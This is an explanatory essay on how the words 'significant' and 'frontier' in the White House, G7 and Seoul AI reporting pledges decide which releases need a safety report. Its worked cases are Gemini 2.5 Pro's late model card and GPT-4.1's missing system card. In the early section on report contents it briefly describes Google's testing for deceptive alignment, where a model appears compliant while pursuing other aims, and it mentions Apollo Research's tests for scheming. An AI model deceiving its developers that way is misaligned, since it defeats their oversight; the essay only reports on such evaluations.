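# Scope qualifiers in AI model reporting pledges: how "significant" and "frontier" decide which releases need a safety report

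## What the reporting pledges promise and who made them

In 2023 and 2024 most of the leading AI companies promised governments that they would publish reports on the capabilities, limits and safety testing of their new models. The promises covered only some releases, and two releases in 2025 led to a dispute over which ones. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March and published its first report on the model 22 days later, on 16 April. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a report, and its spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" (reprinted in AllSides, 2025). Whether either company broke a promise depends on the terms of the pledges it had joined.

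### What a safety report contains

OpenAI calls its reports system cards, and Google calls its own model cards. "Safety report" is a general name for both. The pledges give the fullest description of what these reports should contain. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the text of the July 2023 pledge, companies agreed to describe the safety evaluations they had run, including tests for dangerous capabilities so far as it was responsible to disclose them. Dangerous capabilities might include helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Companies also agreed to report serious limitations that affect what the model is fit for, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing, or red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

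Published reports vary widely in length and detail. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was six pages long, and a governance expert quoted in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) called it "meager". Google also spreads its reporting over several documents, so the date on which it "reported" on a model depends on which document one counts. In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (Google, 2025), dated 16 April, the company promised one longer technical report for each model family, with the next due after the 2.5 series became generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals. By 9 May, Google had updated the card, removing the sentence about dangerous-capability reports from the introduction and adding a note that it might update model cards from time to time. Anyone checking what a company disclosed, and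 when, therefore needs the dated versions.

Businesses that build products on a model use these documents to learn where it fails. Researchers use them as data. The AI Agent Index, a database hosted at MIT, draws on company documents to record what testing each developer has done. Its entry on Gemini 2.5 Pro includes information that outsiders could learn only from the developer. Google tested the model for deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to go along with its developers while pursuing something else. The company compared the results of its internal tests with two thresholds for "instrumental reasoning", levels of ability at which it would treat the model as more dangerous, and concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed neither.

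Anyone with access to Gemini could have measured its coding or arithmetic, but outsiders could know that Google had run this particular test, and how it interpreted the result, only if Google published that information. The conclusion is still Google's judgment of its own test, and readers can check it only as far as the published method allows, but publishing it lets other researchers dispute it.

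The timing of a safety report also matters. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, says in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) that nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into its safety afterwards. A report published weeks after a model's release can still inform researchers, but people will already have been using the model without it.

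### The White House commitments

The oldest of the pledges dates from 21 July 2023, when the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The eight commitments cover subjects from cybersecurity to the labelling of AI-generated images, and the sixth is public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that it is the only one under which the companies agreed to make information about their conduct public. A company could in principle fulfil the other seven without leaving any evidence that an outsider could find.

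Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The document they agreed to, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), repeats July's reporting commitment word for word but changes the sentence that defines which models it covers. A company that joined in September can therefore owe reports for different models than one that joined in July.

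Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, after launching its Apple Intelligence product. The White House announced this but did not specify which of the two texts Apple had accepted.

### The G7 code of conduct

On 30 October 2023 the G7 governments, then under Japan's presidency, published the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023, as archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents). The code came out of talks known as the Hiroshima Process and recommends eleven actions. The third is to publish transparency reports covering evaluations, limitations, effects on society and red-teaming results, similar to those in the White House pledge. The G7 governments added that the reports should be clear enough for businesses and users to interpret what a system produces and use it properly.

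It is harder to tell who is party to this code than to the other pledges, because it never had a signing ceremony. The governments offered it as voluntary guidance that organisations "may endorse", and companies did so by issuing statements, so holding a company to the code first requires finding its statement. Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* declares the company's support alongside the G7 governments and "a group of leading AI companies". Nolan and Kahn count Google among the companies that committed to comply, but Wang and colleagues caution that companies have not signed on to the code in the way they signed national pledges.

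In February 2025, the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, opened a reporting scheme for the code. OECD (2025) named thirteen companies that had already pledged to take part: Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, Salesforce and seven Japanese firms.

### The Seoul commitments

The third pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, comes from the AI summit that the United Kingdom and South Korea hosted in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed to it, and this time the list extended well beyond the United States, to firms such as Mistral AI in France, Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai in China. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025).

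At Seoul, the companies mainly promised safety frameworks, which are different from safety reports. A framework is a company's general policy on which risks it would regard as intolerable, how it will test for them, and what it will do if a model comes too close to posing them. A safety report gives the test results for one model, so a company can publish a framework and still release a model without a report.

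The Seoul text also contains reporting promises, in two places. According to AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies affirmed a list of current best practices, including publicly reporting capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, a shorter version of the White House commitment. They also promised to be publicly transparent about how they assess risks, and to explain what role, if any, governments and other outsiders play in those assessments. They may withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit.

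The White House and Seoul pledges have definite lists of signatories, and the lists overlap only in part.

| Companies | White House commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | July 2023 | May 2024 |
| Cohere, IBM | September 2023 | May 2024 |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | February 2025 |
| Adobe, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | Did not sign |
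| Apple | July 2024 | Did not sign |
| G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu.ai | Did not sign | May 2024 |
| 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax | Did not sign | February 2025 |

Google and OpenAI are in the top row, and both had also committed to the G7 code by the time of their disputed releases. A critic of either company can therefore cite all three pledges, but a critic of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, cannot cite the White House commitments.

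### No penalties and little monitoring

All of these pledges are voluntary, and none carries a penalty. The Biden administration described its own as a first step towards binding rules, and the companies said they intended to keep to it until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Soon after the July 2023 announcement, Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien wrote in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that it was unclear how forceful such commitments would be without legislation behind them. President Trump's administration later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues point out that nobody formally undid the companies' commitments.

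The companies made their 2023 commitments in public, but the White House set up no mechanism to monitor what they did next or to tell the public about it. Wang and colleagues regard this as the commitments' central design flaw. The Seoul commitments are similar in that the companies "agreed to monitor their own work", according to *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

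The G7 code is a partial exception. Its drafters promised to develop monitoring tools, which led to the OECD scheme of February 2025. Companies answer a standard questionnaire about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. In May 2026 the OECD launched a shorter version meant to attract smaller firms, and more than 50 companies had pledged to complete it (OECD, 2026).

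This is more than the other two pledges have, but it would not reveal a missing model card. The questions cover a company's practices as a whole, and the OECD only invites companies to update their answers once a year, so a model released in March without a report need not appear anywhere in them. Companies also write the answers themselves, and according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, the OECD stresses that taking part is not an endorsement or certification.

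In practice, outsiders check whether companies keep their pledges. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists which Seoul signatories have published safety frameworks. Academics score companies against the pledges, and journalists notice when a company doesn't publish a model card. In August 2025, sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google replied that it was fulfilling them (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The dispute remained unresolved because no court or agency has the job of deciding who was right. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, had already argued to Nolan and Kahn in April that if companies kept breaking their promises, lawmakers would have to write transparency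 requirements they could enforce.

### Terms for judging a release

Nobody has the job of ruling on whether a company kept its pledge, so anyone who wants to know has to apply the pledge's text to the facts of the release. A few terms make that easier.

A **scope qualifier** is a word or phrase that limits which models or releases a pledge covers. "Significant" and "frontier" have caused most of the trouble. A **trigger** is the set of conditions that must all hold before a report is due. Suppose a company promises to report on every powerful model it releases to the public. It owes no report on a weak model, however many people use it, or on a powerful model that it keeps for its own staff. To prove that the company broke its pledge, a critic therefore has to show that every condition held, as well as that the report is missing.

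The **reporting lag** is the number of days between the public's first access to a model and the publication of its safety report. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was 22 days. OpenAI declined to publish a system card for GPT-4.1, so that model's lag is undefined and should not be treated as a very long one.

Measuring a lag requires deciding when access began, and companies often open a model to users in stages. An **experimental** release is an early version that people may try but that the company may soon change or withdraw. A **preview** is closer to the finished product but not yet final. **General availability** means the model is a regular product with the company's normal support. Companies define these labels themselves and decide when a model moves from one to the next. The label can affect what a company publishes. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, reported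 that Google issues technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage. Some models never pass that stage, such as Gemini 2.0 Pro, which Google released only as an experimental model, according to a footnote in *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's index of its reports.

The stage of a release is separate from the channel through which people reach the model. Willison (2025) noted in *GPT-4.1* that when the model came out, OpenAI offered it only through its API, which lets programmers connect their own software to a model. Users could not select it in ChatGPT, but any developer could build it into a product for the public.

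**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is a rough guide to capability, since developers have generally made models stronger by training them with more compute, and a company can estimate it before release. None of the three pledges uses it to decide which models need a report, though some later laws do.

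## Reading the scope clauses word by word

Whether OpenAI owed the public a report on GPT-4.1 depends largely on one sentence in the July 2023 White House text, where companies promised reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". Under this wording, the model must be new, it or its release must be significant, the release must be public, and the model must fall within scope. A company can defend a missing report by showing that any one of these four conditions was not met.

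Adding a condition to a definition can widen or narrow it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, compares two drafts of a California AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The earlier draft let a model qualify through either its training compute or its capabilities, which brought more models in. The final draft required both a large amount of compute and a high training cost, and the added requirement could only leave models out. The White House conditions work like those in the final draft.

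### New, significant and public

"New" is the easiest qualifier to interpret. The commitments didn't cover models that companies had already released by July 2023, and *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) accordingly describes them as "not retroactive". Upgrades are harder to classify. OpenAI released GPT-4 before the pledge and added the ability to interpret images afterwards. In an update for the AI Safety Summit in Britain that autumn, OpenAI (2023) called the image generator DALL-E 3 its "first major public release of a new model" since signing. It had also published a system card for GPT-4's vision capabilities, but didn't say whether it thought the pledge required one.

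Neither White House text defines "significant," and the grammar leaves open whether the word describes the model or the release. The first reading depends on what the model can do, and the second on facts about the release, such as how many people get access. A mediocre model released to a hundred million users would be significant only on the second reading.

The red-teaming commitment, a page earlier, uses a very similar phrase, "all major public releases of new models within scope", where "major" clearly describes the release. If the drafters meant the same thing both times, "significant" describes the release too. The White House text is a three-page document for the general public, so loose drafting explains the different wording at least as well as a difference in meaning, which a lawyer might assume when reading a statute.

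"Public release" is also undefined. The text does not distinguish between an early preview and a finished product, or between a chatbot and an API, which made the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro possible.

None of these limits appears in the heading of the commitment, which is simply to report publicly on what models or systems can do, where they fall short and how people should use them. The White House's announcement also left them out. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reproduced and annotated that announcement in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Anyone who read only the announcement would have thought that the companies had promised to report on all their AI systems. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which scored ten developers on how much they disclose,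 notes in a footnote that the companies had "pledged only" to be more transparent about releases within scope.

### More powerful by what measure?

"Within scope" is the only one of the four conditions that the drafters defined. The commitments apply to generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The drafters gave the example, in brackets, of models more powerful than any then released, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan. OpenAI reproduces the definition on its website in *Moving AI governance forward*, which confirms the wording it accepted.

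The definition compares a new model with existing ones but doesn't say how to measure them. Models are good at different things, so someone has to decide how much each ability counts. Suppose a new model scores 80 on coding and 60 on writing, and the best existing model scores 70 and 72. If the two skills count equally, the new model averages 70 and the old one 71, so the new model is out of scope. If coding counts for 60 percent, the same scores give the new model 72 and the old one 70.8, so the new model is in scope. The pledge doesn't specify the tests, the weights, or who should choose them, so in practice each company decides for its own models.

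Better drafting could have narrowed this problem but probably not removed it. *Legal Considerations* notes that capabilities are far harder to measure than training compute, and that good benchmarks for general-purpose models are notoriously difficult to build. A company also usually can't measure a model's capabilities until training is finished.

Even without a measure of power, the wording clearly excludes a model that only equals the frontier, because a model in scope has to be "more powerful". It has to beat the best existing model, not just a typical one. Tim Fist, one of the CNAS researchers, pointed out at the time that the commitments would not apply to any system no more capable than GPT-4.

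Fist thought the pledges also seemed to leave out narrow systems that lack GPT-4's breadth. The text partly contradicts him by naming DALL-E 2 as the model to beat "in the case of image generation". OpenAI treated DALL-E 3 as within scope, although an image generator could hardly be more powerful overall than GPT-4. So it seems each kind of model can have its own frontier. The text names no model to beat for video, speech or music.

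### Two readings of "current"

The frontier has moved a long way since July 2023, so which models are in scope depends heavily on what "current" refers to. On the **fixed reading**, it refers to the day the companies signed, and a model is in scope if it beats GPT-4 as it was then. On the **moving reading**, it refers to the day of each new release, and a model is in scope only if it beats everything then on the market.

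The list of models supports the fixed reading because it names products that people could use in July 2023. The phrase "currently released" also most naturally refers to the time of writing, and a fixed bar is easier for outsiders to check. Early commentary fits this reading too. Fist compared future releases with "today's best" system, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), took the commitments to cover "the next generation" of models. But in July 2023 nobody had to choose between the two readings, because both gave the same answer for the next model released.

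The ordinary meaning of "frontier" supports the moving reading. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Google and OpenAI helped to found, describes frontier AI in *Our mission* as a collection of models that "will shift over time as the field progresses". *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a white paper from the same month as the pledge, calls it "a dynamic category". The pledge's drafters also introduced their list of models with "e.g.", which makes GPT-4 an example of the frontier rather than a fixed definition of it.

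The reading of "current" affects how many releases "significant" excludes. Under the moving reading, every model within scope is the most powerful in the world when it comes out, so it is significant by almost any standard and the word excludes almost nothing. Under the fixed reading, the threshold stays the same while the technology improves, until even companies' cheapest models exceed it. "Significant" then becomes the main filter, separating important releases from the many minor ones that also beat a model from 2023. If we assume that every word in the sentence has a purpose, we have some reason to prefer the fixed reading, but only a modest one, because the rest of the text is loosely drafted.

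### The September change

When eight more companies joined in September 2023, the White House dropped the industry frontier from the definition of scope. For these companies, a model is in scope if it is more powerful overall than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment", so the threshold varies by company.

The White House gave no reason for the change. One possible reason is that companies such as Cohere and Stability AI were unlikely to overtake OpenAI, so the July wording might have committed them to nothing. The new text includes a sentence recognising that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in building AI systems, but the definition still fits some signatories badly. Wang and colleagues point out that some of the companies largely don't develop models, and a company with no model of its own has nothing to compare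 a release with.

"Current" is as ambiguous here as it was in July. It could mean the company's best model in September 2023 or its best model at the time of each release, though the second seems more natural without a list of named products.

### A worked example

In this invented example, every model has a single agreed score for overall power, and three companies sign a pledge on the same day. Alder's best model scores 50, Birch's scores 45 and Cedar's scores 30. Over the next two years they release eight more models, all of them new, significant and public, so whether each one needs a report depends only on scope. The numbers in brackets show the score each release has to beat.

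| Release, in order | Score | July wording, fixed reading | July wording, moving reading | September wording, own best at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch 1 | 48 | No (50) | No (50) | Yes (45) |
| Alder 1 | 60 | Yes (50) | Yes (50) | Yes (50) |
| Birch 2 | 57 | Yes (50) | No (60) | Yes (48) |
| Cedar 1 | 40 | No (50) | No (60) | Yes (30) |
| Alder Mini | 54 | Yes (50) | No (60) | No (60) |
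| Alder 2 | 70 | Yes (50) | Yes (60) | Yes (60) |
| Birch 3 | 67 | Yes (50) | No (70) | Yes (57) |
| Cedar 2 | 55 | Yes (50) | No (70) | Yes (40) |
| Reports owed | | 6 | 2 | 7 |

Under the moving reading, Birch never owes a report, even though its models improve from 45 to 67 and the last is considerably stronger than Alder 1, which did need one. This is because Alder always has a better model on the market when Birch releases one, and the pattern could continue indefinitely. The order of releases matters too. If Birch 2 had come out a week before Alder 1, it would have had to beat only 50, and Birch would have owed a report on the same model.

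This result fits poorly with the companies' statement in the pledge that users should understand the systems they use. A safety report describes one particular model, so Alder's report would not tell Birch's customers how well Birch's safeguards work or where its model fails. The result can still be defended on the grounds that Birch 3 is not unprecedented, because Alder 2 already exists. *Legal Considerations* explains that a law might single out unprecedented models because their capabilities are hard to predict, and that there is less reason to treat a model as a special case as regulators become familiar with it.

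The September wording covers everything Birch releases, but it also requires Cedar to report on a model that scores 40, well below what its rivals offered on the day Cedar signed. It doesn't require a report for Alder Mini, although a cheaper model may reach more people than the company's best one. If "current" meant each company's best model on the day it signed, Alder Mini would need to beat only 50, and all eight releases would need reports.

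A definition of the frontier can move with the technology and still include companies in second place. For membership, the Frontier Model Forum counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Suppose Alder 1 had been out for more than a year when Birch 3 appeared, and Alder 2 for only a few months. Birch 3 would have to beat only Alder 1's score of 60, which it does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent inspections of AI companies, similarly includes any model or system no more than a year behind the state of the art. The Forum describes its definition as deliberately broad, so that more companies can contribute to its work. Its members, including OpenAI and Google, therefore use a wider meaning of "frontier" for membership than the word would have in their pledge under the moving reading.

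### The Seoul and G7 wording

At Seoul, companies again limited their promise to report to frontier models, but they defined the term differently. AGORA's copy of the text defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a model that equals the leader now counts. If Birch 3 had scored 70 instead of 67, it would have met the Seoul definition but not the moving reading of the July definition.

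The plural "models" may make the definition even easier to meet. If "the most advanced models" means the best few on the market, a model could qualify by matching the weakest of them, so Birch 3 might be frontier even at 67. The definition doesn't specify how large that group is or how many capabilities a model must match. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several competing definitions of frontier AI and concludes that it "still lacks an agreed definition".

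The Seoul reporting promise contains neither "new" nor "significant", and it doesn't mention releases. So once a model counts as frontier, a company can't excuse a missing report by calling the release minor or experimental. Read literally, the promise would even cover models a company uses only internally, though probably no signatory understood it that way.

The companies reserved the right to withhold some information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets, but these exceptions belong to a separate promise to be transparent about how they assess and manage risk. They don't appear in the sentence about reporting capabilities and limitations. They also apply only "insofar as" disclosure would cause the harm, and the companies said they should still share the more detailed information with trusted outsiders, including their home governments. The exceptions could justify leaving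 a test result out of a report, but they would be a poor reason to publish no report at all.

The G7 code, by contrast, does repeat the word "significant". AGORA's copy recommends transparency reports "for all new significant releases of advanced AI systems". Here "significant" describes the release, a point the White House text left open. The code doesn't define the word either, and it explains "advanced AI systems" only as "the most advanced AI systems", without giving a date or naming a model for comparison. Under the code, organisations should also act in proportion to the risks, which gives a company another reason to do less for a model it considers safe.

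| | White House, July 2023 | White House, September 2023 | G7 code, October 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "New" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Significant" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Release | Public release | Public release | Release | Not mentioned |
| Models covered | Stronger than the industry frontier | Stronger than the company's own best | "The most advanced AI systems" | Equal to or stronger than the most advanced models |
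| Deadline for a report | None | None | None | None |

OpenAI has described its own practice in both broad and narrow terms. In October 2023 it said that it published system cards "for new AI systems that we deploy", without mentioning power or significance. In February 2025, two months before GPT-4.1, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) said that the company regularly published them for "new frontier AI systems". The later document reported progress on promises made at the AI summits, so OpenAI may have borrowed the word "frontier" from the Seoul commitments. It still used the word broadly, since the system cards it listed included those for Sora, a video generator, and Operator, a web-browsing agent, and neither is an obvious example of a general-purpose model at the frontier.

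### How precise is the rest of the pledge?

The White House commitment contains more than one vague word. Its clearest part is about the contents of a report. The text lists four subjects that a report should cover, and Wang and colleagues turned the whole commitment into seven yes-or-no questions. They had much more trouble with the seventh commitment, in which companies agree "generally" to such things as "protecting children".

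But a list of subjects lets the company decide how much to say about each. It could write one paragraph on each of the four subjects and say that it had kept its promise. Bommasani and colleagues compared six government policies with a list of 100 items that developers could disclose about a model, from its training data to its effects on users. The White House commitments matched seven of the items and the G7 code matched twelve. They also found that government transparency requirements in general are not specific enough. For example, the requirements set no standard for reporting evaluation results.

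The commitment also has no deadline. Companies promised reports "for" their releases, which could mean on the day of release or at some time afterwards. The introduction to the July text gives some support to the first reading. It describes a duty to make sure that products are safe "before introducing them to the public", which includes testing them and making the results public. OpenAI acted consistently with this reading in 2023, when it published its cards for DALL-E 3 and GPT-4's vision capabilities before making either available in ChatGPT. But the introduction states general principles, and the operative sentence sets no date. On the text alone, a critic can say that a report published 22 days after release defeats the purpose of the promise, but not that it breaks an agreed time limit.

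At Seoul, the signatories agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in France, but they set no date for reports on individual models.

The pledge also doesn't specify where a report should appear, or whether a company may spread it over several documents. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a standard format and a single, predictable location, partly because readers otherwise can't tell whether information is missing or published elsewhere. Only the G7 code covers what happens after publication, by asking organisations to keep their reports up to date.

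Even if all these details were in place, people could still disagree about how to apply them. When two members of Wang's team independently scored 16 companies on 30 questions drawn from the commitments, they agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76 percent. The researchers name ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreements. The result shows that careful readers can reach different verdicts from the same documents, but it doesn't measure how often they would disagree about whether a particular release was in scope, because the questions covered all eight commitments and only each company's flagship model.

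The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, might be able to judge whether a company has kept its pledge. Davis Wright Tremaine noted in 2023 that a company that breaks a public promise may be engaging in a deceptive practice, which the agency has general authority to stop. The agency would presumably need to show what the company had promised, and every undefined term would help the company's defence.

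### When the pledge ends

Both versions of the White House commitments expire once "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The companies didn't specify whose regulations would count, or whether a law that dealt only with public reporting would end just the reporting commitment, all eight commitments, or none.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was an early candidate for a policy covering the same issue as the pledges. It required developers of the most powerful models to give information to the government. But Bommasani and colleagues found that it was the only one of the six policies they examined that required disclosure to the government alone, so it hardly covered the same issue as a promise to inform the public. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

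The EU, California and New York have now adopted rules for advanced models, though Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models?* still describes the American rules as a "state patchwork" and looks ahead to a federal framework. A company could now argue more strongly that laws have replaced its 2023 promise, at least where they apply. That argument doesn't work for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in March and April 2025. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply only in August of that year, and California's law took effect in January 2026, so the July 2023 commitments were still in effect under their own terms when the two models came out.

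## Deciding whether a model is "frontier": GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1

Less than seven weeks before releasing GPT-4.1, OpenAI described another new model, GPT-4.5, as "not a frontier model" but published a system card for it anyway.

### The sentence OpenAI deleted

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 as a research preview. The system card became public before the livestream and the official announcement. In it, OpenAI (2025) wrote that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model but the company's largest language model. According to Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, a newsletter post from the time, OpenAI posted the announcement within hours, with an updated card that no longer contained the remark. It is unclear why OpenAI removed it. The company kept the introduction, and OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* page still describes the model as "our largest and most knowledgeable model yet".

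The original card gave two reasons for the label. GPT-4.5 had no major new capabilities compared with OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. It also scored below OpenAI's existing o1, o3-mini and deep research systems on most tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI was comparing GPT-4.5 with its own products, mainly on how much harm each could help someone do.

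Two outside groups that tested GPT-4.5 also placed it below o1. METR estimated that the model could complete tasks that take about 30 minutes with 50 percent reliability. It found the model's performance consistent with OpenAI's own results, which put it between GPT-4o and o1. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, also ranked it between those two.

Interconnects disagreed with the label, mainly because GPT-4.5 was the largest model the public had ever been able to try. But the newsletter rated it about average on most coding and technical tests, behind models such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7. On PersonQA, a test of facts about people, GPT-4.5 answered 78 percent of questions correctly, compared with 55 percent for o1. GPT-4.5 was therefore ahead in size and some kinds of knowledge but behind in reasoning and dangerous capabilities. The White House pledge covers models that are "overall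 more powerful" than the frontier, and that wording doesn't settle how to weigh such strengths against such weaknesses.

The card contained information that people would have wanted whether or not OpenAI called the model frontier. OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 medium risk for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, the highest rating at which its rules allowed a release. It found that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Outsiders might not have learned this if OpenAI had published cards only for models it considered frontier.

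### What GPT-4.1 could do

On 14 April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. OpenAI said in *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API* that the models outperformed GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini "across the board". The announcement also included results for GPT-4.5 and two reasoning models. Some of these results appear below as percentages.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.1 | o1 | o3-mini |
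|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing problems in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 33.2 | 38.0 | 54.6 | 41.0 | 49.3 |
| Editing code (Aider polyglot, diff format) | 18.2 | 44.9 | 52.9 | 61.7 | 60.4 |
| Following instructions over a long conversation (MultiChallenge) | 27.8 | 43.8 | 38.3 | 44.9 | 39.9 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.1 | 36.7 | 48.1 | 74.3 | 87.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.7 | 90.8 | 90.2 | 91.8 | 86.9 |

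GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o on all five tests, and on SWE-bench Verified it also beat the reasoning models. OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 SWE-bench problems because it couldn't run their solutions, but counting those as failures would lower the score only to 52.1.

GPT-4.1 could also take in up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, compared with 128,000 for GPT-4o. It cost $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, compared with $75 and $150 for GPT-4.5 at launch.

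OpenAI said it would switch off GPT-4.5 in the API in July because GPT-4.1 offered "improved or similar performance on many key capabilities" at a much lower cost. Developers who switched to GPT-4.1 would go from a model with a system card to one without.

OpenAI told TechCrunch that because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, "there won't be a separate system card", according to the newsletter Obsolete. OpenAI was now using the word "frontier" to explain why it wouldn't publish a card, whereas in February it had used the word only to describe a model and published the card regardless.

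### Was GPT-4.1 within scope?

GPT-4.1 probably falls outside the July 2023 pledge under the moving reading, which compares a model with the best on the market at its release. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, available since March, scored 51.9 on MultiChallenge to GPT-4.1's 38.3, according to *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade*, a post on the forum LessWrong. heise online's *GPT-4.1 is here* reported that GPT-4.1 also trailed Google's and Anthropic's models on coding, which was OpenAI's main selling point.

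OpenAI's results support the same conclusion. If all five tests in the table count equally, GPT-4.1 averages 56.8, o1 62.7 and o3-mini 64.8. If the other four tests are weighted equally, GPT-4.1 overtakes o1 only when SWE-bench counts for more than about 44 percent of the total. Five tests are only a small sample of what a model can do, but someone would have to choose the weights rather carefully to make GPT-4.1 the most powerful model overall. It set a record of 72 percent on a test of understanding long videos, but a record in one area isn't enough under a definition based on overall power.

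Under the fixed reading, a model is frontier if it beats the original GPT-4. GPT-4.1 qualifies, because it comfortably beat GPT-4o, a later and stronger model than GPT-4. GPT-4.1 nano is a harder case because it scored 80.1 on MMLU, below GPT-4o mini's 82.0, despite OpenAI's claim that the new models won across the board. So even with a fixed threshold, someone has to judge each model in a family separately.

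On this reading, the release must also be significant. OpenAI called GPT-4.1 "a significant step forward in the practical application of AI" in its announcement. Companies praise most of their products, so this is weak evidence of what the pledge's drafters had in mind, but it would be awkward for OpenAI to argue that the release was insignificant. OpenAI also recommended the model as a replacement for GPT-4.5 and offered it to every developer using its API.

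The Seoul definition, under which a model only has to match the most advanced ones, is the hardest to apply. A critic could argue that GPT-4.1 qualifies because it beat o1 at fixing software and equalled it on Graphwalks, which tests whether a model can trace connections through a very long text. OpenAI could reply that GPT-4.1 doesn't match the most advanced models because it scored 26 points below o1 and 39 below o3-mini in competition mathematics. Both arguments are reasonable, because the definition doesn't specify how many capabilities a model must match. Obsolete treats publishing test results at launch as something OpenAI promised at Seoul, but that assumes GPT-4.1 was frontier and adds a deadline that isn't in the Seoul text.

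The G7 code's term "most advanced AI systems" would probably exclude GPT-4.1 for the same reasons the moving reading does. The strongest argument against OpenAI is therefore based on the fixed reading of the White House pledge, and the Seoul commitments provide a weaker one.

### How OpenAI defended the decision

OpenAI's spokesperson later gave a fuller defence in *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, an article by the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, and pointed to two documents. One was OpenAI's 2023 post on AI governance, which refers to models more powerful than the "current industry frontier". CyberScoop presents this as a policy on where OpenAI focuses its testing, but the phrase comes from the White House pledge's definition of scope.

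When OpenAI relied on that definition in April 2025, it implied that it still considered the pledge relevant. It also implied that it was using the moving reading, because GPT-4.1 would have been in scope under the fixed reading. This is probably the best available evidence of how a signatory interprets the clause, although OpenAI offered the interpretation when it already had a missing report to explain.

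OpenAI also argued that GPT-4.1 had no new modalities (kinds of input or output, such as speech) and did not surpass o3. The lack of new modalities is relevant, because much of what OpenAI wrote about GPT-4o's risks may still apply to a model with the same kinds of input and output. But none of the pledges makes new modalities a condition for a report, and GPT-4.1 was a different model whose answers could be better or worse than GPT-4o's.

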